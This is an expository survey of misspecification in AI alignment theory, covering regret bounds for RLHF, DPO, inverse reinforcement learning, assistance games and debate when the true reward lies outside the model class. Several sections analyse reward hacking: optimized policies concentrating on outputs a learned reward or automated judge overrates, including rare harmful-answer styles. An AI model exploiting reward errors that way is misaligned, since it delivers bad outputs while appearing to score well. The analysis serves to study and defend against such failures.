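# Which alignment guarantees survive when the realizability assumption fails

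## What does it mean for the true objective to be realizable?

AI alignment is the study of how to make AI systems do what the people they serve want. Theorems in the field typically concern a procedure for learning what people want, perhaps from their choices between two answers or from the way they act. They give conditions under which the procedure leads to a system that serves those people nearly as well as possible. Most of these theorems require the truth to be among the possibilities that the procedure can represent, a condition learning theorists call realizability.

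Assuming realizability makes proofs much easier, but the assumption often fails in practice. A reward model has limited capacity, and any formula for human behaviour leaves out much of what people do. When a theorem's conditions fail, its guarantee no longer applies, though the method it describes may still work well. A small departure from realizability can barely affect the result or ruin it, and we need a few definitions to tell these cases apart.

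### Classes, distances and regret

Realizability means that the true function belongs to the hypothesis class, the set of candidates a learning procedure chooses from. A reward class is a set of reward functions, which each score every possible response or action, and a policy class is a set of policies, which each give the probability of every response in every situation. All the functions that one neural network can compute as its weights vary form such a class.

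*Is RLHF More Difficult than Standard RL?* (Wang, Liu and Jin, 2023) analyzes preference learning under the assumption that the true reward function belongs to a class the learner knows. The proof needs this assumption because of how the algorithm decides what to ask people. The algorithm keeps the reward functions that fit the human answers so far and discards the rest. If the remaining functions roughly agree about a course of action, it stops asking people about it. This is safe as long as the true reward is among the remaining functions, but if the true reward is outside the class, they can all agree and still be wrong.

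A function class is misspecified if it does not contain the true function. The misspecification level, written ζ, is the distance from the true function to the nearest member of the class, and it depends on the norm, the rule used to measure distance. *Online KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning with Function Approximation under Misspecification* (Hong, Wang and colleagues, 2026) uses a strict norm, the largest gap between the two reward functions over all prompts and responses. If rewards run from 0 to 1 and ζ is 0.05, then some function in the class is within 0.05 of the true reward for every prompt and response. A laxer norm averages the gap over the training data, so it can be small even when the error on a rare prompt or response is large.

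When the true reward falls outside the assumed model class, some error can remain at any sample size. *Towards a Theoretical Understanding to the Generalization of RLHF* (2026) proves that the trained policy's shortfall shrinks in proportion to 1/√n with n data points, so quadrupling the data halves it. The proof assumes that the true reward is linear in known features, and the paper warns that ignoring misspecification could lead people to underestimate alignment errors. Latham and Moharrami (2026) add in *Offline Constrained RLHF with Multiple Preference Oracles* that a developer can always fit a linear score on top of a frozen neural network, but that doing so does not show that the true reward is linear in that network's features.

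Regret measures the value lost to the error, which is the true value of the best available policy minus the true value of the policy obtained. True value is calculated with the real reward function, not the learned one. Papers differ on which policies count as available. Hong and colleagues compare the learner with the best of all policies, including those that no reward function in the class would lead to. *Agnostic Reinforcement Learning* (Li, 2025) compares it only with the best policy in a given class, and does not assume that this policy is optimal. A bound on regret relative to the best policy in a class is called an agnostic guarantee. It holds under any amount of misspecification, but if every policy in the class is bad, the outcome can still be terrible.

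### Where four methods need the truth

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) is a standard way to fit language models to human preferences. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Liu, Shi and Sun, 2026) describes the usual pipeline. Developers fine-tune a pretrained model on good answers to produce the reference policy. Annotators then compare pairs of responses to the same prompt. Developers use these comparisons to train a reward model that scores responses, then use reinforcement learning to shift the language model towards high-scoring ones.

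The Bradley-Terry model connects scores with choices. It gives the probability that a person prefers response A to response B as

P(A preferred to B) = σ(r(A) − r(B)), where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)).

Equal scores give 50 percent, a lead of one point gives 73 percent, and a lead of two gives 88. Only differences matter, so comparisons can never reveal the absolute level of a reward. The reward model is the member of the reward class under which the recorded choices are most probable. The last stage then looks for the policy π that maximizes

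expected reward − β · KL(π ‖ reference policy),

where the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence measures how far π has moved from the reference policy and β sets the price of moving. Over all possible policies this problem has an exact solution: multiply the reference probability of each response by e^(r/β), then rescale so that the probabilities sum to one.

Direct preference optimization (DPO) inverts that solution to find the reward implied by any policy π, which is β times the logarithm of the ratio between π's probability for a response and the reference policy's. DPO puts this implied reward into the Bradley-Terry formula and fits the policy to the comparisons, with no separate reward model. Shi, Song and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding the Performance Gap in Preference Learning*, describe the assumption behind each method: two-stage RLHF needs its reward class to contain the true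 reward, and DPO needs its policy class to contain the optimal policy. If both assumptions hold and data is unlimited, the two methods reach the same optimal policy. Shi and colleagues doubt that both usually hold, and point to a well-known system in which a 6-billion-parameter reward model was used to train a 175-billion-parameter policy.

Realizability also requires the Bradley-Terry formula to be correct. Wang and colleagues prove that if the curve σ is unknown, even with only two candidates for it, comparisons cannot determine which policy is optimal, however large the reward network is.

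Inverse reinforcement learning infers a person's reward function from their behaviour. To do this it needs a behavioural model, a rule that turns a reward function into behaviour. The classic rule is that people act optimally. The Boltzmann rule instead makes the probability of an action proportional to the exponential of its value, so people choose better actions more often. Realizability here requires that the reward class contain the person's reward and that the behavioural model turn that reward into what the person really does. The second condition can fail even for a perfectly rational person. *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) gives the example of someone teaching a robot to make coffee. Making a cup efficiently would be a poor lesson, so a good teacher would stop to show the robot where the spare supplies are. An algorithm that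 assumes every action is optimal would misread this detour. The paper advises designers to expect users to violate the assumption that people act optimally.

The same paper introduced assistance games, in which the robot knows that it does not know the objective. The game starts by drawing a reward parameter θ at random from a prior distribution that both players know. Only the human sees θ, but both receive the same reward, and the robot updates its beliefs about θ as it watches the human act. Because θ is drawn from the prior, it always lies in the prior's support, the set of values to which the prior gives some probability. A real person's objective is not drawn from the robot's prior, so it may lie outside the support. Its probability would then stay at zero, because Bayesian updating multiplies the prior probability by the likelihood of the evidence.

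Researchers have made the prior's support much larger. *AssistanceZero* (2025) reports a game with about 10^400 possible reward parameters, where earlier work had around ten or fewer. This is a computational advance, but the larger set may still omit a given person's objective. The robot also needs a model of human behaviour, because what it can infer from an action depends on what the human would have done under other objectives. *The Specification Trap* (2025) raises a more basic doubt. If some human values are incommensurable, meaning that no common scale ranks them, there is no true utility function for any prior to include.

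In debate, the fourth method, two AI systems argue about a question before a human who could not answer it alone. This method does not search a class. *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2023) models the human as an oracle, a function that returns yes or no to any question of limited length. The right answer to the large question is defined as whatever a long procedure would output if it could consult this oracle at every step. A debate protocol must satisfy completeness and soundness. Completeness means that when the right answer is yes, the honest debater wins with high probability against any opponent. Soundness means that when the right answer is no, a dishonest debater has only a low probability of getting a yes. In the paper's protocols, the verifier needs to ask the human only a small, fixed number of questions, however long the procedure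 is.

In debate, realizability is the assumption that the human oracle is correct. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (2025) describes recursive debate as breaking a problem down until the pieces are simple enough for the human to judge. If the human judges some of those pieces wrongly, the debate can reach a false conclusion even when both conditions hold, because the theorem defines success by the oracle's answers, not by the facts.

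### What a learner settles on when the truth is missing

Reward models and most inverse reinforcement learning methods use maximum likelihood or Bayesian updating. Statisticians have known for decades that, in a misspecified class, both converge to the member nearest to the truth in KL divergence. For a true distribution g and a hypothesis f, the divergence D(g ‖ f) is the average of log(g/f) over data drawn from g. It is zero when g and f are equal and positive otherwise.

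Maximum likelihood picks the hypothesis with the highest average log-probability on the data. As the data grow, that average approaches a constant minus the divergence D(g ‖ f). The constant is the same for every hypothesis, so the hypothesis with the smallest divergence ends up with the highest likelihood (Stanford lecture notes, *MLE under model misspecification*, 2016). White showed in *Econometrica* in 1982 that the estimate converges to a well-defined limit, which may or may not give the correct value of the quantity of interest. He also showed that the standard statistical tests are no longer valid.

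Berk (1966), in *Limiting Behavior of Posterior Distributions when the Model is Incorrect*, had already treated the Bayesian case. With a finite set of hypotheses, the posterior probability gathers on those that minimize the divergence. *Misspecification in infinite-dimensional Bayesian statistics* (2006) extends the result to much larger models. How fast this happens is clearest with two hypotheses A and B. In the derivation by Liang (2022), in *Information and Learning in Economic Theory*, the odds of A against B after t observations are roughly

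prior odds × exp( t · [D(truth ‖ B) − D(truth ‖ A)] ).

The exponent grows with every observation, so even a slight advantage in fit becomes near-certainty.

Suppose a coin is fair, but a learner considers only two hypotheses, that heads has probability 0.4 or that it has probability 0.7. The first hypothesis has a divergence from the truth of ½·ln(0.5/0.4) + ½·ln(0.5/0.6), or about 0.020. The same calculation gives about 0.087 for the second. Each flip therefore adds 0.067 on average to the log odds in favour of 0.4. After 100 flips the total is about 6.7, which corresponds to odds of e^6.7, or nearly 800 to 1. A learner that began with even odds and has seen 50 heads and 50 tails therefore assigns more than 99.8 percent probability to a false hypothesis.

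The word "typically" is needed because luck matters at this sample size. About one run in seven gives 56 heads or more, and the odds then favour 0.7 instead. With 1,000 flips, the odds favour 0.7 in fewer than one run in a thousand, and they are typically around 10^29 to 1 against it.

Those odds give no sign that both hypotheses are false. A posterior only compares the members of the class with one another, so one member can be far more probable than the rest and still fit the data badly. A statistician who compared the predicted share of heads with the observed share would soon notice the poor fit, but the updating rule includes no such check. Fixing this requires changing the rule or the class.

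The posterior can behave differently when two wrong hypotheses are equally close to the truth. *Bayesian Convergence and the Fair-Balance Paradox* (Autzen, 2018) discusses a fair coin and a Bayesian who is sure that it favours either heads or tails. Suppose the probability of heads is 0.4 under one hypothesis and 0.6 under the other. Because of the tie, the log-odds have no drift and move up or down by about 0.41 at each flip. After 100 flips, a swing of one standard deviation gives odds of nearly 60 to 1 for one hypothesis, but later flips can reverse it. Berk had also allowed for this, with an example in which the posterior never settles down.

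### Why good prediction does not guarantee good decisions

Learning can succeed without realizability, as it does in classification. A learner receives labelled examples and returns a classifier, a rule that assigns one of two labels to each new example. The agnostic guarantee, as Li states it, is that with high probability the classifier's error rate exceeds that of the best classifier in the class by at most a chosen ε, whatever process generated the examples. This is possible exactly when the class has a finite VC dimension, a measure of how many examples its members can label in every possible way. The learner only has to pick the classifier that makes the fewest mistakes on the sample. For a class of 1,000 classifiers and 10,000 examples, a standard calculation shows that, with 95 percent probability, every classifier's observed error rate is within about 2.3 percentage points of its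 true one. The chosen classifier's true error rate is then within about 4.6 points of the best in the class.

This works because the learner compares hypotheses by the loss that matters, which the coin learner did not do. Suppose that before each flip the coin learner is offered a ticket that costs 0.55 and pays 1 on tails. It is sure that the probability of heads is 0.4, so it values the ticket at 0.60 and buys. The ticket is worth 0.50, so the learner loses an average of 0.05 per flip indefinitely, and more data only make it more confident in buying. A learner that believed the other hypothesis would value the ticket at 0.30 and decline, so it would make the better decision even though its hypothesis is further from the truth. An agnostic learner that tracked what buying and declining would each have earned would soon stop buying.

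Such a record is easy to keep for a coin, since every flip shows what the ticket would have paid, whether or not anyone bought it. Acting in the world usually reveals less. One labelled example tests every classifier in the class at once, whereas one action shows only its own reward. Li names two difficulties that reinforcement learning adds to prediction: the learner has to explore to get informative data, and it has to allow for errors it may make later. A policy also changes which situations arise, so the average error on the training data may be a poor guide to the error in the situations the policy leads to.

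*Mitigating Covariate Shift in Misspecified Regression with Applications to Reinforcement Learning* (Amortila, Cao and Krishnamurthy, 2024) gives a precise example of the last problem, and its construction carries over to rewards. Suppose that 99 percent of the training responses are ordinary, with true reward 0.4, and 1 percent are of a rare kind with true reward 0. The reward class has two functions. The first is too high by 0.05 everywhere, so it gives 0.45 to ordinary responses and 0.05 to the rare kind. The second is exactly right about ordinary responses but gives the rare kind 0.49. The misspecification level is 0.05, because the first function is never off by more than that. But the first function's mean squared error is 0.0025, while the second's is 0.01 × 0.49², or about 0.0024, so least-squares fitting with unlimited data picks the second. A policy that then maximizes the learned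 reward produces only the rare kind and earns a true reward of 0 instead of the 0.4 it could have earned.

The chosen function predicted better by the usual measure, but optimizing it led to the inputs where it was wrong.

### Three grades of failure

How a guarantee fares without realizability depends on how the extra loss grows with ζ.

In the mildest case, called graceful degradation, the guarantee keeps its form but gains an extra loss that shrinks to zero with ζ at a modest rate. For example, if a learned reward is within ζ of the true reward on every response, a policy that maximizes the learned reward has a regret of at most 2ζ, because the learned reward can overrate the chosen response by at most ζ and underrate the best one by at most ζ.

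Amplification means that the extra loss is ζ times a large factor. The factor may be the dimension of the problem, its horizon (the number of steps in a task) or a density ratio, which is how much more often the optimized policy produces something than the training data did. *Learning with Good Feature Representations in Bandits and in RL* (2019) considers choosing among actions whose rewards are nearly linear in d features. It proves that the loss per round remaining after long learning is at most ζ√d, ignoring constants and logarithms. Liu and colleagues list 4,096 features for the language model LLaMA 7B, which would make the factor 64. On a reward scale from 0 to 1, a misspecification of 0.01 would then allow a loss of 0.64 per round, so the bound guarantees very little. This is a worst case, but the paper shows that the bound cannot be improved much when there are about as many actions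 as rounds.

In the example of the rare responses, the density ratio is 100, because those responses made up 1 percent of the training data and all of the policy's output. Amortila and colleagues prove that least squares can have a squared error of nearly the density ratio times ζ². Here that product is 100 × 0.0025 = 0.25, so the reward can be off by almost 0.5. They also show that a different fitting method avoids the factor of the density ratio. It compares two candidates only where they differ by clearly more than ζ. In the example, they differ that much only on the rare responses, where the first function fits much better. The grade therefore depends on the method as well as its assumptions, and a better method can improve it.

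In a collapse, the worst grade, an arbitrarily small misspecification allows a large loss, however much data there is. The same example becomes a collapse if nothing limits the density ratio. If the first function is off by only 0.001 and the rare kind makes up four training responses in a million, least squares still selects the second function, the policy produces only the rare kind, and the regret remains 0.4. Making ζ even smaller does not help, because an even rarer response can cause the same regret.

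## When does a small error in a learned reward stay small

Suppose training has produced a learned reward r̂ that differs from the true reward r, and a policy π̂ maximizes r̂. A short calculation shows which differences cost true reward. Let e = r̂ − r be the error, which is positive where the learned reward is too high, and let π* be the best policy. Because π̂ maximizes the learned reward, π* scores no higher than π̂ on it. Replacing r̂ by r + e and rearranging gives

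regret ≤ (average of e under π̂) − (average of e under π*).

Regret therefore comes from overrating the trained policy's responses or underrating the best policy's responses. Underrating a bad response adds no regret. Neither does an error that is the same for every response to a prompt, because it shifts both policies' average rewards equally and cancels.

### When the error is small everywhere

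If the error never exceeds ζ in either direction, the two averages differ by at most 2ζ, which gives the bound on regret mentioned earlier. This bound can't be improved. Suppose two responses have true rewards of 0.60 and 0.50, and the learned reward gives both 0.55. Then ζ is 0.05, and a policy that picks the second response loses 0.10, which is 2ζ.

The same argument covers a task with H steps. A policy's total learned reward differs from its total true reward by at most ζ per step, or Hζ in total, so the regret is at most 2Hζ. For an agent that takes 50 steps with ζ = 0.01, the bound is 1 point out of a possible 50. If the possible total reward grows in proportion to H, the bound stays a constant fraction of it. If the total always lies between 0 and 1 but each step can still be wrong by ζ, the bound becomes a larger fraction of the possible total as H grows.

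The lemma assumes that π̂ fully maximizes the learned reward. Any shortfall adds to the regret. The lemma also assumes that only the reward is wrong, and that the policy's actions have the consequences the optimizer expects.

The reward error doesn't need to be small in every situation, since the calculation involves only the errors on what the policies π̂ and π* do. Hong and colleagues cite Li and Yang (2024), who use a weaker condition that limits the error only in situations the relevant policies reach. But nobody knows before training which situations those will be.

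### When the error is small only on average

Nobody can check a reward model on every possible response. Developers can measure its average error on data like the training data. To use that error to bound the optimized policy's regret, they also need coverage, which measures how well those data represent what the policy does.

Let ε be the root-mean-square error on the training distribution. Suppose that neither π̂ nor π* produces any response more than C times as often as the training distribution does. The mean squared error under either policy is then at most Cε², and the regret is at most 2ε√C. This bound is 4ε when C is 4 and 2,000ε when C is a million.

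A rare output with a badly inflated score shows why the factor is needed. *How to post-train on a surrogate* (Dandapanthula, Sadhuka and colleagues, 2026) analyzes a language model trained against an automated judge that stands in for human experts. Good outputs have a true reward of 0 and bad ones −1, but the judge overrates the bad ones. Suppose it scores them +0.5 and the base model produces one bad output in 1,000. The judge's root-mean-square error on the base model's outputs is then √(0.001 × 1.5²), or about 0.047, which looks small. But a policy that maximizes the judge's score produces only bad outputs, so its true reward is −1. It produces them 1,000 times as often as the base model, and multiplying the root-mean-square error by √1,000 gives 1.5, the judge's error on a bad output.

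Liu and colleagues explain that optimization systematically concentrates on regions where the reward model's error is large and positive, so the policy's own outputs overrepresent those errors.

More labels help only if they cover the right outputs. In the same model, suppose there are 100 equally likely kinds of bad output, and each expert label corrects the judge only on the kind it covers. With these numbers, the theorem of Dandapanthula and colleagues implies that even after about 71,000 labels on the base model's own outputs, there is a 95 percent probability that enough kinds remain uncorrected for strong optimization to produce almost nothing but bad outputs. About 1,500 labels are enough if the outputs come from what they call the envelope distribution, which favours any output that a policy trained on some plausible reward would produce often. "Plausible" here means within a set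 distance of the judge, and they concede that developers typically can't verify this assumption. In their experiments on clinical notes and on a controlled sycophancy task, labels reduced reward hacking when applied to envelope samples but not when applied to base-model samples.

Another approach is to change how the policy uses the learned reward. *Pointwise or Pairwise* (Lee, Kim and colleagues, 2026) compares a greedy policy, which picks the response with the highest learned reward, with a pessimistic one, which first lowers the reward of responses that the data cover poorly. The greedy policy needs data on every response that some function in the class would rank first, while the pessimistic policy needs data only on the best policy's responses, which can be far easier to get. The pessimistic policy's regret bound still contains the average error multiplied by the square root of a coverage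 factor.

### Error-regret mismatch

*The Perils of Optimizing Learned Reward Functions* (Fluri et al., 2025) studies the gap between average error and regret in general. A reward model has an error-regret mismatch if it has low error on its data distribution but leads to a policy with large regret. For a given error tolerance and regret limit L, a data distribution is safe if every reward model within the tolerance leads only to policies with regret below L. The paper measures error as the mean absolute error divided by the range of the reward, and it scales regret so that the worst policy has a regret of 1. Lukas Fluri's summary of the paper sets out the theorems.

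The positive theorem covers any distribution that gives every action in every situation some probability. For each such distribution there is an error tolerance small enough to make it safe. In a one-step choice among responses to a single prompt, it is enough that

error < (smallest probability of any response) × L / √2,

and the paper shows that this condition is within a factor of √2 of the best possible. For language models the tolerance is absurdly small. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens there are about 10^47 possible responses of ten tokens, so the least likely one has a probability of at most 10^−47. The error would have to be smaller still.

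The negative theorem starts from a fixed error tolerance. A data distribution is unsafe if some policy has a regret of at least L and the distribution gives everything that policy does a combined probability below the tolerance. The proof constructs a reward model that gives the highest possible reward to everything the bad policy does and is correct everywhere else. The bad policy is optimal under this model, and the model's average error is within the tolerance because the data so rarely include that policy's actions.

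Fluri's example is a chatbot that should refuse dangerous requests. A harmful answer can be written in many styles, and one that replaces every space with a cat emoji will hardly ever appear in the training data. A reward model could rate that style highly with almost no effect on its measured error. If there are at least 100 such styles and the tolerance is 1 percent, no data distribution is safe, because probabilities add up to 1 and at least one style must have a probability of 1 percent or less.

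The two theorems are compatible because they fix the data distribution and the error in a different order. For any given distribution, a small enough error guarantees low regret, but for any given error, some distributions allow high regret. Which theorem matters in the long run depends on realizability. If the class contains the true reward, more data can push the error below any tolerance. If it doesn't, the error can stop falling while still above the tolerance, and the low-regret guarantee then never applies.

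These worst-case results treat training as a black box. They show that a dangerous reward model would pass the test, but not whether training would ever produce one. Fluri notes that deep learning often does better than the worst case. The paper also proves that a list of linear inequalities describes exactly which distributions are safe, but their coefficients depend on the true reward, so developers can't use them as a check. Similar problems persist when training penalizes departures from the reference policy, a protection the next section examines.

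### Why a good approximation may go unused

The 2ζ lemma is about the reward function that training returns, but a class can contain an excellent approximation that training passes over.

Least squares did this in the earlier example of the rare responses, where its squared error was nearly Cζ². Amortila and colleagues also show how the amount of data comes in. With n data points and a finite class F, the squared error on the new distribution is at most of order

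Cζ² + C·log|F| / n.

Only the second term vanishes as the data grow. For linear classes, the amplification also depends on the features. Lee and colleagues credit Maran and Szepesvári (2025) with finding the exact factor, called the Lebesgue constant, by which least squares can magnify a uniform error.

Their alternative, disagreement-based regression, avoids the factor C. It compares each candidate f with every rival g only on inputs where the two differ by at least 3ζ, and picks the candidate whose worst comparison is least bad. Suppose g is the good approximation. Where f and g differ by less than 3ζ, f is within 4ζ of the truth, which is acceptable. Where they differ by at least 3ζ, f is always further from the truth than g. A bad candidate therefore can't make up for large errors on rare inputs by being slightly more accurate on common ones, because the comparison leaves out inputs where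 f and g are close.

With unlimited data, the squared error is at most 17ζ² whatever C is, which limits the regret of a maximizing policy to about 8ζ. Poor coverage then only increases the amount of data needed. However, Amortila and colleagues say the method doesn't appear to be computationally tractable, because the comparisons make the objective neither smooth nor convex. The theorem shows that the data contain enough information to avoid amplification, but it doesn't provide a practical way to train a large reward model.

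Lee and colleagues describe a different way to miss a good function, one that is simple to fix. Suppose every response earns 0.75 more on an easy prompt than on a hard one, and response A is always better than response B by 0.125. In the data, B makes up three quarters of the responses to easy prompts but only a quarter of those to hard ones. The class has two functions, neither of which depends on the prompt. One correctly rates A higher by 0.125, and the other rates B higher by 0.25. Least squares on the raw scores picks the wrong one because B appears mostly on easy prompts, where scores are higher. More data only make that choice more certain, and the policy keeps losing 0.125 by choosing B. Fitting the differences between two responses to the same prompt removes the 0.75 and soon finds the right function. Comparison data like those in RLHF already have this advantage, though comparing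 responses removes only errors that all responses to a prompt share.

If the error is bounded only on average, no fitting method can guarantee small regret. Lee and colleagues prove that for every learner, even one whose policy comes from outside the class, some true reward at root-mean-square distance ε from the class forces an expected regret of at least ε√C/48. Their construction spreads the misspecification over many prompts. On each prompt, a rarely sampled response is slightly better or slightly worse than the usual one, with no pattern to learn from, and the data contain too few examples per prompt to tell which. The number of prompts grows with the dataset, so the theorem doesn't rule out learning any fixed problem given enough data.

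This is consistent with the result for disagreement-based regression because the two use different norms. The construction puts all the error on the rare responses, where it is ε√(2C). The uniform misspecification level is therefore that large, and the forced regret is only proportional to it.

### What if the learner can choose its data?

So far, the data have been fixed in advance. A learner that chooses which responses are rated could fill gaps in the data itself. Researchers first worked out the limits of this approach for rewards that are nearly linear in d known features.

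*Misspecified Linear Bandits* (Ghosh, Chowdhury and Gopalan, 2017) studies bandits, problems in which a learner repeatedly picks an action and observes its reward. It proves that for any algorithm with the best possible regret on truly linear problems, there is some problem where a single action departs from the linear rule and the algorithm's average loss per round never goes to zero. Such an algorithm neglects actions that the linear model rates as poor, so it can miss one that is actually the best. The result allows that one departure to be large, so it doesn't show what happens when every departure is small.

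Du, Kakade and colleagues (2019), in *Is a Good Representation Sufficient for Sample Efficient Reinforcement Learning?*, showed that small departures can be just as harmful. Their hard case is a binary tree with H levels in which only one of the 2^(H−1) final states has a reward. In a simpler, one-step version, one response out of a million has reward 1 and the rest have 0. Each response has a feature vector of length 1, and the dot product of any two different vectors is at most 0.1 in absolute value. About 11,000 features are enough to make this possible. A linear reward that uses the winning response's own vector as its weights predicts 1 for the winner and between −0.1 and 0.1 for the others, so the true reward is within 0.1 of linear. This holds whichever response is the winner, so the features give no clue to which one it is. Each query to a losing response eliminates only that response,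 so the learner needs about half a million queries on average to find the winner.

In this example, prediction is easy because a model that always answers 0 is wrong about one response in a million, but finding the best response is hard.

In the full task, finding a policy within ½ of the optimum with probability 0.9 takes a number of attempts of at least the order of

min( number of states, 2^H, e^(dζ²/16) ).

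The bound holds even if the learner knows exactly where each action leads, and even if the features approximate the value of every action under every policy to within ζ. But if the features represent the optimal values exactly and the task has no randomness, an algorithm from 2013 finds the optimal policy in a number of attempts that grows only polynomially. The proof of the bound needs ζ to be at least about √(H/d), so an arbitrarily small ζ is a problem only if the number of features, d, can grow without limit. With d fixed, the difficulty disappears as ζ goes to zero, so this isn't a collapse in the sense used here.

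Du and colleagues also prove an exponential bound for a learner whose policy class contains the optimal policy exactly. Realizability of the policy class is therefore not enough by itself, so the agnostic setting Li studies looks even harder.

About a month later, in *Learning with Good Feature Representations in Bandits and in RL*, Lattimore, Szepesvári and Weisz showed how much larger the error can get when a learner avoids the exponential search. Their learner measures the rewards of a small core set of responses and extrapolates to the rest by least squares. It picks the core set so that extrapolation magnifies errors as little as possible, and Kiefer and Wolfowitz proved in 1960 that this magnification can be kept to roughly √d for any set of features. The predicted rewards are then wrong by at most ζ(1 + √(2d)), and by the lemma the regret is at most twice that.

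With 10,000 features, this guarantees a regret of at most about 285ζ after fewer than 90,000 measurements, however many responses there are. For some sets of 10,000 features, guaranteeing 3ζ would take about 10^60 measurements. In the million-response example, ζ√d is more than 10 on a reward scale from 0 to 1, so the bound is too large to rule anything out. For long tasks, the paper's bound on the loss also has a factor of 1/(1 − γ)², where γ is the discount applied to each later step. This factor is 10,000 when γ = 0.99.

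Later work found conditions that remove the factor √d. One is sparsity, meaning that few of the features matter. Lattimore and colleagues had been only modestly optimistic that sparsity would help, but *Does Sparsity Help in Learning Misspecified Linear Bandits?* (2023) shows that it does. If only s of the d features matter, a learner can reduce the regret to the order of ζ with about (d/ζ)^s queries. For two relevant features out of 10,000 and ζ = 0.01, that is on the order of 10^12 queries. Another algorithm needs fewer queries, a number polynomial in s/ζ, but its regret is of order sζ.

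Amortila and colleagues showed in 2024 that the kind of coverage also matters. The lower bounds apply when the data cover only the features, so that a few measured responses stand in for the rest. If the data cover the responses themselves, with a bounded density ratio, disagreement-based regression removes the amplification in long tasks too. For a language model, this would require training data containing every kind of response the optimized policy might give.

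The table lists the single-step bounds without the sampling error that shrinks with more data. C is the largest density ratio.

| What is small | Method and conditions | Bound on regret | Grade |
|---|---|---|---|
| Error of the learned reward on every response (ζ) | The policy maximizes the learned reward | 2ζ | Graceful |
| Distance from the truth to the class on every response (ζ) | Disagreement-based regression, finite C | About 8ζ | Graceful, but no efficient algorithm known |
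| Distance from the truth to the class on every response (ζ) | Least squares, finite C | 2ζ√C | Amplification |
| Distance from the truth to a linear class on every response (ζ) | A few well-chosen queries, d features | About 3ζ√d | Amplification |
| Root-mean-square error on the training data (ε) | Finite C | 2ε√C | Amplification, which no learner can avoid in general |
| Root-mean-square error on the training data (ε) | No limit on C | None | Collapse |

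## Does limiting optimization protect against errors in the reward?

The large factors in the previous section come from policies that concentrate on responses the training data rarely contain. Developers can try to prevent this by keeping the policy close to the reference policy. They can penalize divergence from it, pick the best of a limited number of samples, or pick at random among the better options. Each approach has a guarantee that doesn't require the learned reward to be right, but the guarantees differ in which kinds of error they allow and in what they ensure.

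### The KL penalty when errors are small everywhere

Let η be 1/β, the inverse of the price of moving, so that a larger η means stronger optimization. Hong and colleagues judge a policy π by the regularized objective

J(π) = (average true reward under π) − KL(π ‖ reference policy)/η.

The best policy for this objective, π*, multiplies each reference probability by e^(ηr) and rescales. Substituting that formula into the definition of KL divergence shows exactly how far any other policy falls short:

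J(π*) − J(π) = KL(π ‖ π*)/η.

Training on a learned reward r + e, where e is the error, produces a policy π̂ that multiplies the probabilities of π* by e^(ηe) and rescales. It follows that KL(π̂ ‖ π*) is the logarithm of the average of e^(−η(e − ē)) under π̂, where ē is the average error under π̂. Hoeffding's lemma, a standard inequality, limits such an average for any quantity that stays within a fixed interval. Since the error stays between −ζ and ζ, the KL divergence is at most η²ζ²/2. Dividing by η gives

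J(π*) − J(π̂) ≤ ηζ²/2.

With η = 10 and ζ = 0.05, the loss is at most 0.0125. The 2ζ lemma also applies to J, but it gives a looser bound of 0.1. The new bound is smaller whenever η is below 4/ζ, which is 80 here. It also shrinks faster as the error falls, since halving ζ cuts the new bound to a quarter but the lemma's bound only to half.

However, J subtracts a penalty from the true reward, so it can fall only slightly when the true reward falls a lot. Consider a prompt with a good response worth 1 and a bad one worth 0, and a reference policy that gives the good response once in about 22,000 tries. With η = 10, π* gives the good response half the time. If the learned reward underrates the good response by 0.05 and overrates the bad one by 0.05, π̂ gives the good response only 27 percent of the time. The average true reward drops by 0.23, but J drops by only 0.011, because π̂ stays closer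 to the reference policy and its penalty is 0.22 smaller. Without any penalty, the policy would choose the good response every time. When errors are this small everywhere, the penalty can reduce the true reward far more than the errors would.

Hong and colleagues also analyze a learner that collects its own ratings over T rounds. In each round, their algorithm fits a reward function to the past ratings by least squares. It then raises the predicted reward of each response by a bonus, which is larger where functions that agree on the past data disagree about that response. The bonus also includes ζ, to allow for misspecification. Finally, the algorithm samples a response from the KL-regularized policy for the raised predictions and receives a noisy rating. According to their theorem, the total regret in J is, with probability at least 1 − δ, at most of order

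η · [ log(NT/δ)·d + Tζ² ].

N is the number of functions in the class. The eluder dimension d measures roughly how often a learner that has fitted all the earlier responses can still be wrong about a new one. As T grows, the term containing d vanishes from the per-round regret, which leaves a regret of order ηζ².

That remainder looks too small, given the lower bounds in the previous section. Suppose one response out of 10^20 has reward 1, the rest have reward 0, and the true reward is linear in about 3.7 million features to within 0.01. If the reference policy is uniform and η is 92, the best possible J is about ½. A learner that tries a trillion responses will almost certainly miss the one with reward 1, so it loses about ½ per round. The expression in the theorem is only about 0.01 per round, up to a constant, and the discrepancy grows as ζ shrinks. The term Tζ² probably needs another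 factor that grows with d, which would make this a case of amplification.

The theorem also requires the error to be small on every response, and the learner must know ζ to set the bonus. If ζ is unknown, Hong and colleagues suggest running copies of the algorithm with different guesses and selecting among them, which adds some regret. In tasks with H steps, the misspecification term becomes ηH³Tζ², and H³ is 125,000 for 50 steps.

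### When errors are rare but large

A KL penalty only delays exploitation of a rare, large error. The automated judge from the previous section scored bad outputs 0.5 instead of −1 and correctly scored good ones 0. KL-regularized optimization against these scores multiplies the odds of a bad output by e^(0.5η). The rate of bad outputs rises from 0.1 percent in the base model to 1.2 percent with η = 5, 13 percent with η = 10 and 96 percent with η = 20.

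Monteiro Paes, Mackraz and colleagues (2026), in *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment*, prove that this pattern is general. The true reward lost by training on a learned reward depends on the error through the exponential e^(ηe). They also derive exactly how much learned reward the optimal policy gains:

gain = [ KL(π̂ ‖ reference) + KL(reference ‖ π̂) ] / η.

This follows from the formula for π̂, because the logarithm of its ratio to the reference policy is η times the learned reward, minus a constant. Averaging that logarithm under each policy and subtracting gives the result. Earlier work had only an upper bound proportional to the square root of the KL divergence. Developers can estimate the gain before training, usually from fewer than a thousand base-model samples per prompt. But the gain is in the reward used for training, and the true reward can still fall. In the judge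 example with η = 20, the judge's average score rises by 0.48 while the true reward falls by 0.96.

If both the learned and the true reward lie between 0 and 1, the penalty ensures some coverage, because neither π̂ nor π* can produce a response more than e^η times as often as the reference policy. The bound for average errors then limits the loss in J to at most 2ε·e^(η/2), where ε is the root-mean-square error on the reference policy's responses. With η = 10 this is about 300ε, so the bound is useful only if the reward model is very accurate.

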